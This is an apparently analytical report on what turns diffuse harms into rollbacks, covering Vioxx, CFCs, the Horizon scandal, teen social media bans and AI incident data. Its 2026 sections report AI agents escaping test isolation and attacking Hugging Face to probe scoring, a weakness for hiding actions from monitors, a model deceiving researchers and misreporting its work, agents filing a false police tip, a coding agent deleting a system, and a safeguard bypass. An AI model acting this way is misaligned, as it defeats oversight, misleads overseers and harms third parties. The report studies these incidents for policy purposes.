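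Substitutes for most uses did not yet exist as products when the treaty was signed, though people often credit them for its success. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, said it could supply alternatives in about five years if regulation created a market for them. The company expected US restrictions anyway, and a treaty would impose similar costs on its foreign competitors. The prospect of substitutes made the treaty easier to sign, and the restrictions then made them profitable to develop. Governments could start with a partial cut and tighten it as replacements and evidence arrived. Every country eventually joined, and the world has eliminated about 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990.

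One country banned most CFC spray cans four years after scientists first hypothesized that CFCs damage the ozone layer, and countries agreed on a treaty 13 years after the hypothesis. Both decisions came before there was proof that people had been harmed. Officials may have been willing to act early because CFCs stay in the atmosphere for decades, so waiting for clear damage would have made much more of it unavoidable.

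### The Post Office's Horizon system

In 1999 the British Post Office started installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu. Errors in the software made it look as though money was missing from branches, and the Post Office held the subpostmasters who ran them responsible for the shortfalls. LBC's *Post Office names Fujitsu’s replacements to run scandal-hit Horizon system* reports that around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015. Others paid the supposed losses out of their own savings.

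These victims were identifiable, unlike those of Vioxx, and many suffered terribly. The harm was diffuse because it occurred one branch at a time over many years. Each shortfall could plausibly be blamed on the subpostmaster, which made the failure of attribution unusually damaging. The Post Office told some subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems, and English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. A subpostmaster could see only one branch's accounts, while the pattern that pointed to the software was spread across hundreds of branches.

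The trade publication Computer Weekly published several subpostmasters' stories in 2009. The same year Alan Bates, who had lost his branch after disputing its losses, helped found a campaign group, and 555 people eventually sued the Post Office together. In 2019 the High Court ruled that Horizon contained "bugs, errors and defects" and that there was a "material risk" that it had caused the shortfalls, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. The Post Office paid £57.75 million to settle, most of which went on legal costs. Courts began to overturn convictions, but they had to consider each appeal separately.

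In January 2024 the broadcaster ITV showed *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the campaign. Nine days after the first episode, the government promised a law to clear the remaining victims as a group. In May, Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own version. The court's findings had been public for more than four years, so the drama gave ministers little new information. It made millions of voters angry about those findings, and the government's response shows that shock can move an institution that has failed to act on good evidence.

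It moved the government towards redress. By 30 September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received over £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

Horizon has not been withdrawn. The Post Office extended Fujitsu's contract to the end of March 2027, and in May 2026 it named Accenture and One View Commerce to take over the system and help build a replacement. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon software replacement contract* (2026) reported the following month that the software contract was still unsigned. The Post Office had earlier tried to build a replacement itself, but The Independent's *Post Office extends deal to use scandal-hit Horizon software* reports that it dropped the project amid concerns over cost. Its technology chief, Paul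 Anastassi, expects to remove the last of Horizon by 2030, according to Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step*. He says the platform has more than 80 components and connects to the Post Office's core finance system.

The Post Office was arguably right to keep Horizon, because it could not serve customers without some system in its branches, and the 2019 judgment found the version then in use much more reliable than the earlier ones. By 2015 the Post Office had stopped prosecuting people based on Horizon's figures, which ended the worst of the harm without removing any software. But that restriction came 16 years after the rollout, and it did not help those already convicted.

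### Social media and minors

Concern about teenagers' mental health grew after 2017, when the psychologist Jean Twenge linked a rise in depression among American teenagers to smartphones. In 2024 the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt made a similar case in his bestseller *The Anxious Generation*. South Australia's premier, Peter Malinauskas, has said he took up the issue after his wife read the book and told him to do something about it. Newspapers campaigned for an age limit, and bereaved parents told their children's stories. In November 2024 Australia's parliament passed a law requiring large platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts.

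Reddit is challenging Australia's social media age law in the High Court and says the evidence did not call for it. Its lawyer argued that two parliamentary inquiries had not recommended the ban and that the eSafety Commissioner, the government's online safety regulator, had not advocated for it, according to HeadTopics' *High Court hears Reddit and Digital Freedom Project challenge*. The government told the court that the law protects children from seven risks, including addictive use, poor sleep, depression and suicidal thoughts, according to Biometric Update's *Australia’s High Court weighs free speech challenge to social media age law*.

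#### The dispute over causation

Researchers disagree about how much of this harm social media causes. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. The psychologist Candice Odgers argued in a review of Haidt's book that such correlations may arise because young people who are already unhappy spend more time online. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that existing research did not show that social media was changing adolescents' health across the population.

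Even 0.4% of the variation could matter if it reflected cause and effect, which the surveys cannot establish. That share corresponds to a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations between heavier and lighter users, and a causal effect of that size could push many thousands of teenagers in a large country over the threshold for depression.

Facebook's early history provides better evidence of causation. The site opened to American colleges one group at a time from 2004, so the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin could compare students who already had it with students who were still waiting. Such a comparison is normally impossible once everyone has adopted a product. They found in 2022 that Facebook's arrival worsened students' mental health. But the students were young adults using a much simpler site, so the result may not apply to a 13-year-old on TikTok.

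Experiments that pay people to quit social media for a few weeks have produced mixed results and may miss part of the effect. A teenager who gives up Instagram alone loses touch with friends who are still there, which would not happen if they all left together. This is one of Haidt's main reasons for favouring a rule that applies to everyone of the same age.

#### Where the restrictions stand

Australia's under-16 social media ban took effect on 10 December 2025, and by mid-January platforms had removed or restricted more than 4.7 million accounts. *Early Lessons from Australia's Teen Social Media Ban* (Jahangir and Scott, 2026) reports that after three months the regulator had seen no clear fall in under-16s' complaints about cyberbullying or image-based abuse. More than 80% of under-16s were still using social media in August, according to *Australia's Under-16 Social Media Ban Falls Short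 as Most Teens Remain Online* (Outlook India, 2026). The High Court heard the constitutional challenges to the ban on 3 and 4 November 2026 but has not yet ruled (ABC News, *Australia's highest court hears challenges to social media ban for children*, 2026).

Poor compliance also makes it difficult to learn whether a well-enforced ban would help. If children's mental health does not improve, critics and supporters could disagree about whether to blame the theory behind the law or its enforcement. Because the law took effect across Australia on the same day, researchers have to compare Australian children with those in earlier years or other countries.

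In the United States, pressure has come mainly through the courts. Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026) describes two verdicts in March 2026. A New Mexico jury found against Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, in a case about misleading users over safety and enabling child sexual exploitation. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for the harm their products had done to a young woman known as KGM and awarded her $6 million. In June the judge refused to overturn the verdict, and in July Meta appealed, according to Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

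KGM's victory complicates the earlier point that courts may reject individual claims when a product only slightly raises a common risk. The jury could consider her own history and the companies' design choices, and did not have to estimate the average effect of social media on teenagers. But one jury's finding about one person cannot settle the scientific dispute, and there has been no second verdict in Los Angeles to show whether other jurors would agree. The next cases in line were settled or withdrawn, most recently when Snap settled on 2 November, two days before opening statements. Cybernews' *Snap settles teen harm lawsuit over Snapchat’s addictive features* reports that the next test trials should begin in March 2027.

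The lawsuits have nevertheless changed the products. On 26 August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every US state and territory and agreed to change how Instagram and Facebook work for teenagers. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan (2026), in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance*, put the sum at $17.1 billion, while CNA's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* reports up to $18 billion. According to CNA, $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar settlements with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. The Straits Times' *Meta, Snap head to trial in another case about social media’s harms* (2026) adds that part of the deal depends on YouTube and TikTok making similar changes, such as limits on daily screen time. Without such terms, teenagers might move from Instagram to its competitors.

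### What turned each harm into a decision

| | Vioxx | CFCs | Horizon | Social media and minors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | Placebo group in APPROVe | None; past measurements and models | None; claimants pooled their cases | Partial and disputed |
| Image or story | None needed | Maps of the ozone hole, after the aerosol bans | Television drama | Parents' accounts, a bestseller and KGM's case |
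| Verdict | None before withdrawal | None | 2019 judgment | Two in the US in 2026; none before Australia's law |
| Substitute | Other painkillers | Ready for sprays, promised for other uses | None ready | Exempt messaging apps and games, for some purposes |
| Who could act | Merck or regulators | National governments, then a treaty | The Post Office for the system, Parliament for convictions | Legislatures, courts and the companies |
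| Time to a decision | Nearly 4 years after VIGOR | 4 years to the US aerosol ban, 13 to the treaty | 15 years from first press reports to the Act | 8 years from Twenge's warning to Australia's ban |
| Result | Withdrawn | Phased out | Redress; system still in use | Restricted, with weak compliance |

Unlike the two products that remain, the two that disappeared had substitutes. Patients could take another painkiller, and manufacturers could plan for a refrigerator without CFCs, but a Post Office branch could not do its accounts without Horizon. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, though the contrast between the Airbus A320's quick fix and the 737 MAX's long grounding fits the same pattern. Like the Post Office, customers who have built their daily work around an AI agent could be unable to stop using it even after a court has found it faulty.

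Publicity and verdicts had more effect on what happened to victims and company finances than on whether a product stayed in use. The Horizon drama quickly led to a law, but the law dealt with convictions, not with use of the software. Merck withdrew Vioxx without a comparable story or verdict because it had a clear trial result and control over the product. The aerosol bans show that governments can act on much weaker evidence when a product is easy to give up. Neither strong evidence nor public shock was necessary in every case, and how much of either was enough depended partly on how hard the product was to give up.

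All four cases ended in some kind of action, so they cannot show how many diffuse harms led to none. Onakpoya and colleagues' 462 medicines cannot show this either, since all were eventually withdrawn. *Characteristics of drug safety alerts issued by the Spanish Medicines Agency* finds that only about 5–7% of drugs that are the subject of a safety alert leave the market. The rest should not all be counted as regulatory failures, because a new warning or a narrower use is often the right response.

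The delays are also biased, because they exclude harms that still await a decision, and those are likely to be the slowest. This may partly explain why withdrawals of newer drugs look faster in the review. A drug launched in 2005 could be counted only if it was withdrawn within about eight years, whereas one launched in 1955 could be counted even if its withdrawal took almost six decades. All of these records also omit harms that nobody has measured. The harm from Vioxx might have gone unmeasured for longer if Merck had not happened to be testing the drug against a placebo for another disease.

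## What has stopped AI systems so far

The AI Incident Database allows a rough count of how often recorded harms from AI lead to no action, because its editors collect news reports of harm whether or not anyone acted. Perez used it to find out how often something stopped the system involved, what stopped it, and what was missing when nothing stopped it.

### Stops in 1,213 recorded incidents

In May 2026 the database contained 1,480 incidents dating back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop his questions and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, answer them for the other 1,400, each without access to the other's answers. The models first screened for whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 incidents and left 1,213. Perez resolved their disagreements with rules he had registered beforehand and decided the disputed cases about agentic systems and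 physical harm himself.

About 80% of these incidents (972) involved no stop. In the other 241, the stop came about in one of five ways.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government or agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
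| A technical cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Somebody usually had to decide to stop an AI system. In 2016, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day of its release, after it began producing racist messages. In 2022, a Brazilian court halted facial recognition on the São Paulo metro. Technical cutoffs, which the title of the AI Kill Switch Act introduced in Congress in July 2026 suggests, were the least common kind of stop.

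Of the 41 court orders, 28 rested on public law, such as constitutional or human-rights law. The other 13, about 1% of all the incidents, came from private claims such as breach of contract. Private lawsuits rarely stopped a system directly, though they may have more effect through the threat of damages.

### Whether physical harm makes a stop more likely

Perez found no clear sign that physical harms lead to stops more often than other harms do, as we would expect if rollback required a crash. The system's autonomy made more difference. The system was stopped in 18% of incidents involving non-agentic tools (155 of 883), 23% of those involving systems that assist a human decision (48 of 210) and 32% of those involving agentic systems (38 of 120).

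He then used logistic regression, a method that estimates how several factors together affect the odds of an outcome. Among harms of the same type, the odds of a stop were about three times as high for agentic systems as for non-agentic ones. Once he held autonomy constant, the type of harm did not significantly predict a stop (p = .10). If the type of harm made no difference, chance alone would produce differences this large about one time in ten.

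That result does not prove that the type of harm is irrelevant. But at the same level of autonomy, physical harms led to somewhat fewer stops than other harms, a tendency that runs against the claim being tested.

The 32% figure also needs care because Perez counts self-driving cars and patrolling robots as agentic, and 81 of his 120 agentic incidents involved physical safety. The higher stop rate therefore reflects vehicles and robots more than software that books flights or manages money. He cannot tell whether institutions stop agentic systems more often because they are warier of autonomous machines or because the danger is greater.

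### Who had the power to stop the system

Perez also found that all 972 systems that kept running could, in principle, have been stopped. In 340 incidents, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. In the other 632, either nobody had built the technology needed to stop it, or the technology existed but nobody had the legal authority to use it.

| Type of harm | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share lacking authority |
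|---|---|---|---|
| Economic | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical | 13 | 51 | 20% |

COMPAS, a program that estimates whether defendants will reoffend, is a typical case of missing authority. Critics documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, and defendants challenged it in court. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to keep using it, with some cautions, and no other institution was responsible for reviewing or suspending it. The harm that critics describe is diffuse, since it lies in a pattern across many criminal sentences, but they could still attribute it to a named product, and the complaint got a court hearing.

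These figures weaken the claim that AI systems are rolled back only after a crash. When a recorded harm was economic or societal and the system stayed in use, the usual reason was that nobody had the power to order a stop. A legislature can grant that power without waiting for a disaster, although the research on focusing events suggests that passing such a law may also take a shock.

Some existing powers to stop AI systems are better suited to crashes than to gradual harms. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding stop requirements in only seven. In South Korea, government agencies can require an emergency shutdown to prevent "imminent harm to people's lives or bodies", which would not cover a slow rise in missed debt payments. Vietnam's authorities can suspend a system after a serious incident. The EU AI Act is broader because it lets authorities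 act against a high-risk system that follows the rules but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act also requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but gives no public authority the power to use it.

### Problems with the count

The two models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80% of incidents, but they agreed on what could have stopped it in only about 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa tends to be low when most cases fall into one category, as they do here. Still, when Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which the models agreed, he changed five, so two models can make the same mistake.

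The split between missing authority and missing technology is even less reliable, because no agreement figure exists for it. A coding rule also required the models to treat harm from deepfakes and other AI-generated content on platforms as a legal gap, even though no technology can reliably screen out such content in advance. Classifying those cases as technical would give figures lower than 92% and 90%.

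The study also defines "stop" narrowly. In 2016 a security robot at a Silicon Valley shopping mall collided with a small child, and the mall took its robots off patrol within days. Perez codes this as no stop because the harm was already complete. Yet he counts Uber's decision to suspend testing after the death in Tempe as a stop, so the line is hard to draw. Both were rollbacks in the sense used here, so the share of incidents without a rollback could be well below 80%. On the other hand, coding all the contested cases as no stop would raise the figure to about 86%.

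The database's most important limitation for diffuse harm is that it includes an incident only if somebody reports it publicly and alleges that it would not have happened without the AI system. The customer who missed a debt payment, with a 9% chance that the money agent was to blame, would have no such incident to report. Harms in the database have therefore already been detected and, at least by allegation, attributed to an AI system. Perez's comparison between types of harm applies to the two remaining steps, pressure and decision.

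Economic harm can have a specific date and victim, as when a scammer uses a cloned voice to empty someone's bank account. The database is weighted towards such visible events and has little on the slow losses that researchers expect from AI agents. It may also miss harms that companies stopped quietly, which would make stops look rarer than they are.

### What follows a harm when nothing stops it

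*What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) covers all kinds of responses, including those made after the harm had ended. The study used GPT-4 Turbo to classify what followed 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC repository, another public collection based mainly on news reports.

| Response | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Public statement by the party responsible | 541 | 51% |
| Investigation | 357 | 34% |
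| Lawsuit or other legal action | 176 | 17% |
| Removal of content or recall of a product | 121 | 11% |
| Change to the system's design | 112 | 11% |
| Compensation | 65 | 6% |
| Discontinuation of a product or feature | 47 | 4% |

If no incident involved both a removal and a discontinuation, the two together would cover 168 incidents, or 16%. Some of those removals involved only a single video or image, which is not a rollback. Counting later withdrawals therefore does not add many rollbacks that Perez's narrow definition excluded, although the two studies used different databases and categories.

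The smallest figures are the least certain. GPT-4 Turbo matched human judgements about responses 87% of the time in a test sample. The 13% error rate is about three times the reported 4% share of incidents that ended in discontinuation, so the true share could be quite different.

AI companies carried out 39 of the 47 discontinuations and 97 of the 121 removals and recalls. Xiao and colleagues found public outcry in only 9% of incidents. The type of victim may matter more than outcry. Richards and colleagues report tentative evidence that companies respond more substantively when the victim is an organisation, for example with a formal investigation where an individual user might get a blog post.

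### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Both databases mostly cover older, simpler systems. The decisions about the most capable models of 2026 had different triggers, and in Anthropic's case nobody had shown any harm.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was the same model as Mythos 5, but with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had some of its safeguards removed and was available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run infrastructure. On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company withdrew both models for everyone. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

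The government disclosed no specific finding about national security beyond the demonstrated way around the filters. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and already known, and that other public models could do similar things. If so, the withdrawal did little to stop anyone determined to get the capability. Anthropic then trained a filter that blocked the method, and by 1 July, 19 days after the order, Fable 5 was available worldwide again.

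A demonstration of this kind can trigger a withdrawal for several of the same reasons a crash can. It happens on a particular day, it concerns one named product, and an official who doubts it can ask to see it again. It also identifies a defect that engineers can try to fix, which made the withdrawal easier to end. Nobody could demonstrate in the same way that an agent raises the rate of missed debt payments from 1.0% to 1.1%.

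The government had no law designed for stopping AI models, so it used an export-control power. An executive order on AI signed a week earlier gave it no basis for stopping them. When officials wanted OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 later that month, they relied on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI complied under protest. A lack of legal authority is therefore less of an obstacle when a government is determined to act and can present the danger as a matter of national security. Economic harm to consumers would be harder to use as grounds for an export-control order.

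### The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's pause

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with reduced safeguards. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. Around 700 of them helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers. METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack and concluded that it seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test's automatic scoring worked.

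Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI needed several more days to trace it to its own agents, and until then it could not correct the tests that had caused it. OpenAI's first public account described a single system going astray, but later reports replaced that account.

This incident came closer to a crash than any other AI incident of 2026. It had a date and a named victim, and investigators could attribute it to one company's agents, though nobody was physically hurt. It led to a broad review of what OpenAI's models had been doing. By late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

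OpenAI paused training in the months after the attack, but the more immediate trigger was an incident in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained it and stopped training its most capable models. During the pause, the company had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and cut off the models' internet access. It resumed training on 1 October.

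OpenAI judged for itself when training was safe to resume. On 22 October METR and Redwood reported several further weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

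The pause took nothing away from customers, so it was not strictly a rollback. OpenAI released three new models that September, GPT-6 Astra, Sol and Luna. Pausing training can still hurt a company racing its competitors, but it does not deprive users of a product they depend on, as removing Horizon would have done.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as an improved model for tasks done without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the company dropped the release after internal tests in which the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

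Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI's milder explanation that the model was not as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. The explanation includes no score or threshold, so it is unclear whether the model failed a limit that OpenAI had fixed in advance or whether managers looked at the results and decided they were not good enough. The difference matters because a company under commercial pressure can more easily reverse a judgement than disregard a published limit.

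On 17 November OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. For customers, the cancellation amounted to a delay of a few weeks.

The case is still relevant to diffuse harm, because an agent that misreports its work could mislead millions of users a little at a time, and each would have difficulty noticing. OpenAI's testers could compare what the model had done with what it reported. They detected a tendency that might have taken years to show up in statistics after release, and nobody had to prove that it had harmed a particular customer. But they were deciding about a model that no customer relied on yet.

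### The call for a recall

Further incidents led to a public demand for a much larger rollback. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed that its models had acted in unintended ways on other organisations' websites. The Insider's Russian-language report *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* relays the details from Bloomberg. One model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder case, and agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a State Department form, which nobody processed. Anthropic considered the consequences minimal and restricted some of its models' internet access during testing.

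The next day Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, called for a recall in *We must recall open-ended AI agents with internet access from the market* (Marcus, 2026). He argued that similar failures at OpenAI and Anthropic showed that the current generation of agents could not be trusted. He said companies should remove them from sale until they could fix them, "just like a car with defective brakes". Two weeks earlier, in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026), he had complained that there had been no recall and relayed an Axios count of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI companies' agents, most of them not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

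The comparison with brakes is partly apt. If customers get the same models that misbehaved in testing, those tests are evidence about the products too, just as a software fault in one car or aircraft is evidence about others that run the same software.

But a car recall normally covers a particular model with an identified defect. Marcus's proposal covers a whole category of products from competing companies, with no known repair and no earlier version that is clearly safe. It also applies to products on the market, while the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic reported involved test versions of their technology, according to Bloomberg. Taking agents off the market would not have kept OpenAI's test agents out of Hugging Face. Cutting off internet access during training and testing addresses that danger directly.

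The US government asked for disclosure instead. Its statement came on 9 October, before Marcus's post, so it was a response to the incidents, not to him. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) described it as a mandate in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. According to RMF24's Polish report *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo*, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies they must report incidents immediately and repair the damage, but named no penalties. Marcus compared this to asking criminals to file monthly reports on their crimes.

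"Mandate" may also have been too strong a word. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that in mid-November the task force was still discussing national reporting standards and the administration had announced no mandatory requirements. No recall followed either. On 24 November, Marcus (2026) still objected in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* that agents could roam the internet and that company heads decided which models to release.

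The government responded more strongly to the June bypass than to the October agent activity, which did more tangible harm. In June, it forced two models off the market within three days of Fable 5's release over a demonstrated bypass with no known harm. After agents submitted false information to public bodies, it asked for better reporting. Officials may have seen the June capability as more dangerous than a batch of incomplete visa forms. Anthropic had also told them that the October activity was over, and a narrower remedy was available.

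### Crashes, demonstrations and measurements

| Decision in 2026 | Trigger | Who decided | What has resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Demonstration of a way around safeguards | Commerce Department, for foreign nationals; Anthropic, for everyone else | Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July |
| Pause in OpenAI's training, September | Near miss, two months after the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI | Training on 1 October |
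| Cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Measurement in internal tests | OpenAI | A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November |

None of these three decisions followed a crash in the ordinary sense. The Hugging Face attack is the nearest equivalent, and the models that customers used stayed on sale after it. Only one of the decisions took a product away from its users. It was based on a demonstration, and it was also the only one that a government forced on a company.

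OpenAI made both of its decisions alone, about systems that were still in training or awaiting release. Measurements were enough to stop a product before launch, when customers would not lose anything they already had. It is less clear whether a measured harm would be enough to remove an agent that millions of people use every day. OpenAI's 2025 withdrawal of a GPT-4o update that had made the model too flattering is better evidence on this than anything that happened in 2026.

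## Subtle errors and manipulation by AI agents

OpenAI's testers could check GPT-6.1 Astra's reports against its actions, but someone who uses an agent at work often sees only the finished document, code or advice, and may miss a mistake in it. Manipulation is even harder to notice, because people who change their minds seldom know exactly why.

### Invented cases in court filings

Courts have repeatedly caught a subtle kind of AI error, the invented legal citation. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case from June 2023, lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The citations had ordinary names and dates, and looked genuine until someone tried to find the decisions.

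*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the legal researcher Charlotin, records court decisions rather than errors. With a few exceptions, it includes a case only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, so it omits invented citations that nobody checked.

The list contained 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). It had 1,398 in early May 2026. Vaquill (2026), a legal technology vendor, found 2,184 on it in October, 1,492 of them from the United States. The list grew by about five entries a day both before and after early May. The problem is no longer growing as fast as it did in 2025, but it has not shrunk despite three years of publicity and fines.

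Judges have mostly responded by disciplining whoever filed the document. Of 50 decisions that Charlotin lists from 22 April to 6 May 2026, 18 involved lawyers and 28 involved people representing themselves. Nine of the lawyers faced penalties of $1,000 to $17,200, and some also had to take extra training or were reported to their bar association. None of the people representing themselves had to pay, and most received a warning. No court in this group restricted an AI tool.

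Only four of the 50 entries name the tool, and three of those tools are made for legal research, which is surprising if the main problem is lawyers using general chatbots for work they were not designed to do. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which specialist tools gave false information 17% to 33% of the time, even though they look up real documents before answering. It also describes a new court rule requiring filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

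There is a good argument for punishing the lawyer when a brief cites cases that an AI tool invented. Lawyers have a duty to check the briefs they sign, checking takes minutes, and careless lawyers would switch to another tool if one were banned. But the same reasoning protected Tesla's Autopilot after the Florida crash, and it means nobody has to ask why the tools keep inventing cases.

An invented citation would be more likely to become a public event if it helped to decide a case. This has started to happen. In May 2026, Georgia's supreme court threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin attributes the invented citations to both a prosecutor and a judge. In April, a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award that relied on nonexistent authorities. If someone went to prison because of an invented precedent, the error would have an identifiable victim.

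### Outages and AI-assisted changes

Faulty code can affect far more people than a faulty brief, but no large company appears to have publicly attributed a 2026 outage to code that AI wrote. Amazon came closest, after four serious incidents hit its retail website in one week in March 2026. One prevented shoppers from checking out for about six hours.

In *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, Roytburg (2026) relays a Financial Times report about an internal document prepared for a meeting on outages at Amazon. The document originally named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back months, but that reference was gone by the time of the meeting. Amazon says the outages were "separate, unrelated" and that none involved AI-written code. It acknowledges that in one outage an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal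 wiki, but it blames user error and systems that let the error spread too far.

Amazon says it updated its internal guidance afterwards. Roytburg reports that a senior vice president, Dave Treadwell, also told staff to expect "controlled friction" when they changed the most critical parts of the store. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* describes a stricter rule that required less experienced engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for every AI-assisted change. Amazon denies introducing such a rule.

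A similar argument had followed an outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system*, Amazon's coding agent Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon's reply that the cause was "user error — specifically misconfigured access controls", and that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer may have given the agent too much access and the agent may then have used it badly. Amazon told the Financial Times that it had since made peer review mandatory and trained its staff (*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services*, 2026). Peer review could help whether the engineer or the agent was more to blame.

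Surveys suggest that such incidents are common, though the best-known figure comes from Undo, which sells debugging software and so has an interest in the result. *AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that 81% of the 300 senior engineering leaders surveyed at large US and British companies had seen an incident or outage "linked to" AI coding tools in the previous six months. "Linked to" can mean much less than "caused by", and a leader at a large company could answer yes on the basis of one small incident. The leaders also said that 35% of AI-generated code went into use before their engineers fully understood it.

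An error that passes review and goes unnoticed for long enough becomes harder to reverse. The July bug behind Microsoft's email failure in November 2026 is an example, though the company says AI was not involved. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that tests had missed the bug because they used different traffic and less powerful hardware, and that Microsoft's normal rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that old. Engineers had to write a new update while the service was down.

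### What companies meant by rolling back an agent

In 2026, many news outlets reported that 74% of large companies had rolled back a customer-facing AI agent. If companies withdraw agents that readily, diffuse harm might be less of a problem than it seems.

The figure comes from a survey of 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. ITPro's *AI agents aren’t cutting it in customer service* notes that Sinch commissioned the survey. Sinch sells communications technology to businesses, so it has a commercial interest in persuading them that agents need better infrastructure.

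Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* uses the words "shut down or roll back", and TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren't failing less, they're seeing failures sooner* says the 74% had done this to at least one agent. A company that went back to last week's version for an afternoon could therefore count the same as one that abandoned agents altogether. TechRadar adds that 62% of companies had such agents running. If both percentages describe the same companies, at least 12% had withdrawn an agent and had none running.

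The regional summaries in Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) vary more than Sinch suggests when it says the result holds in every region. In France, 90% of organisations had rolled back an agent, while in Britain 38% of leaders reported no rollbacks, so at most 62% reported one. Such a wide gap between neighbouring countries may mean that respondents understood the question differently.

The rate was also higher, at 81%, among companies with the most mature controls. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring revealing more failures, which would support the view that measurement leads to rollback. But those companies may instead have a higher rate because they run more agents. If each agent had a 10% chance of being withdrawn, a company with five agents would have a 41% chance of withdrawing at least one, and a company with twenty an 88% chance.

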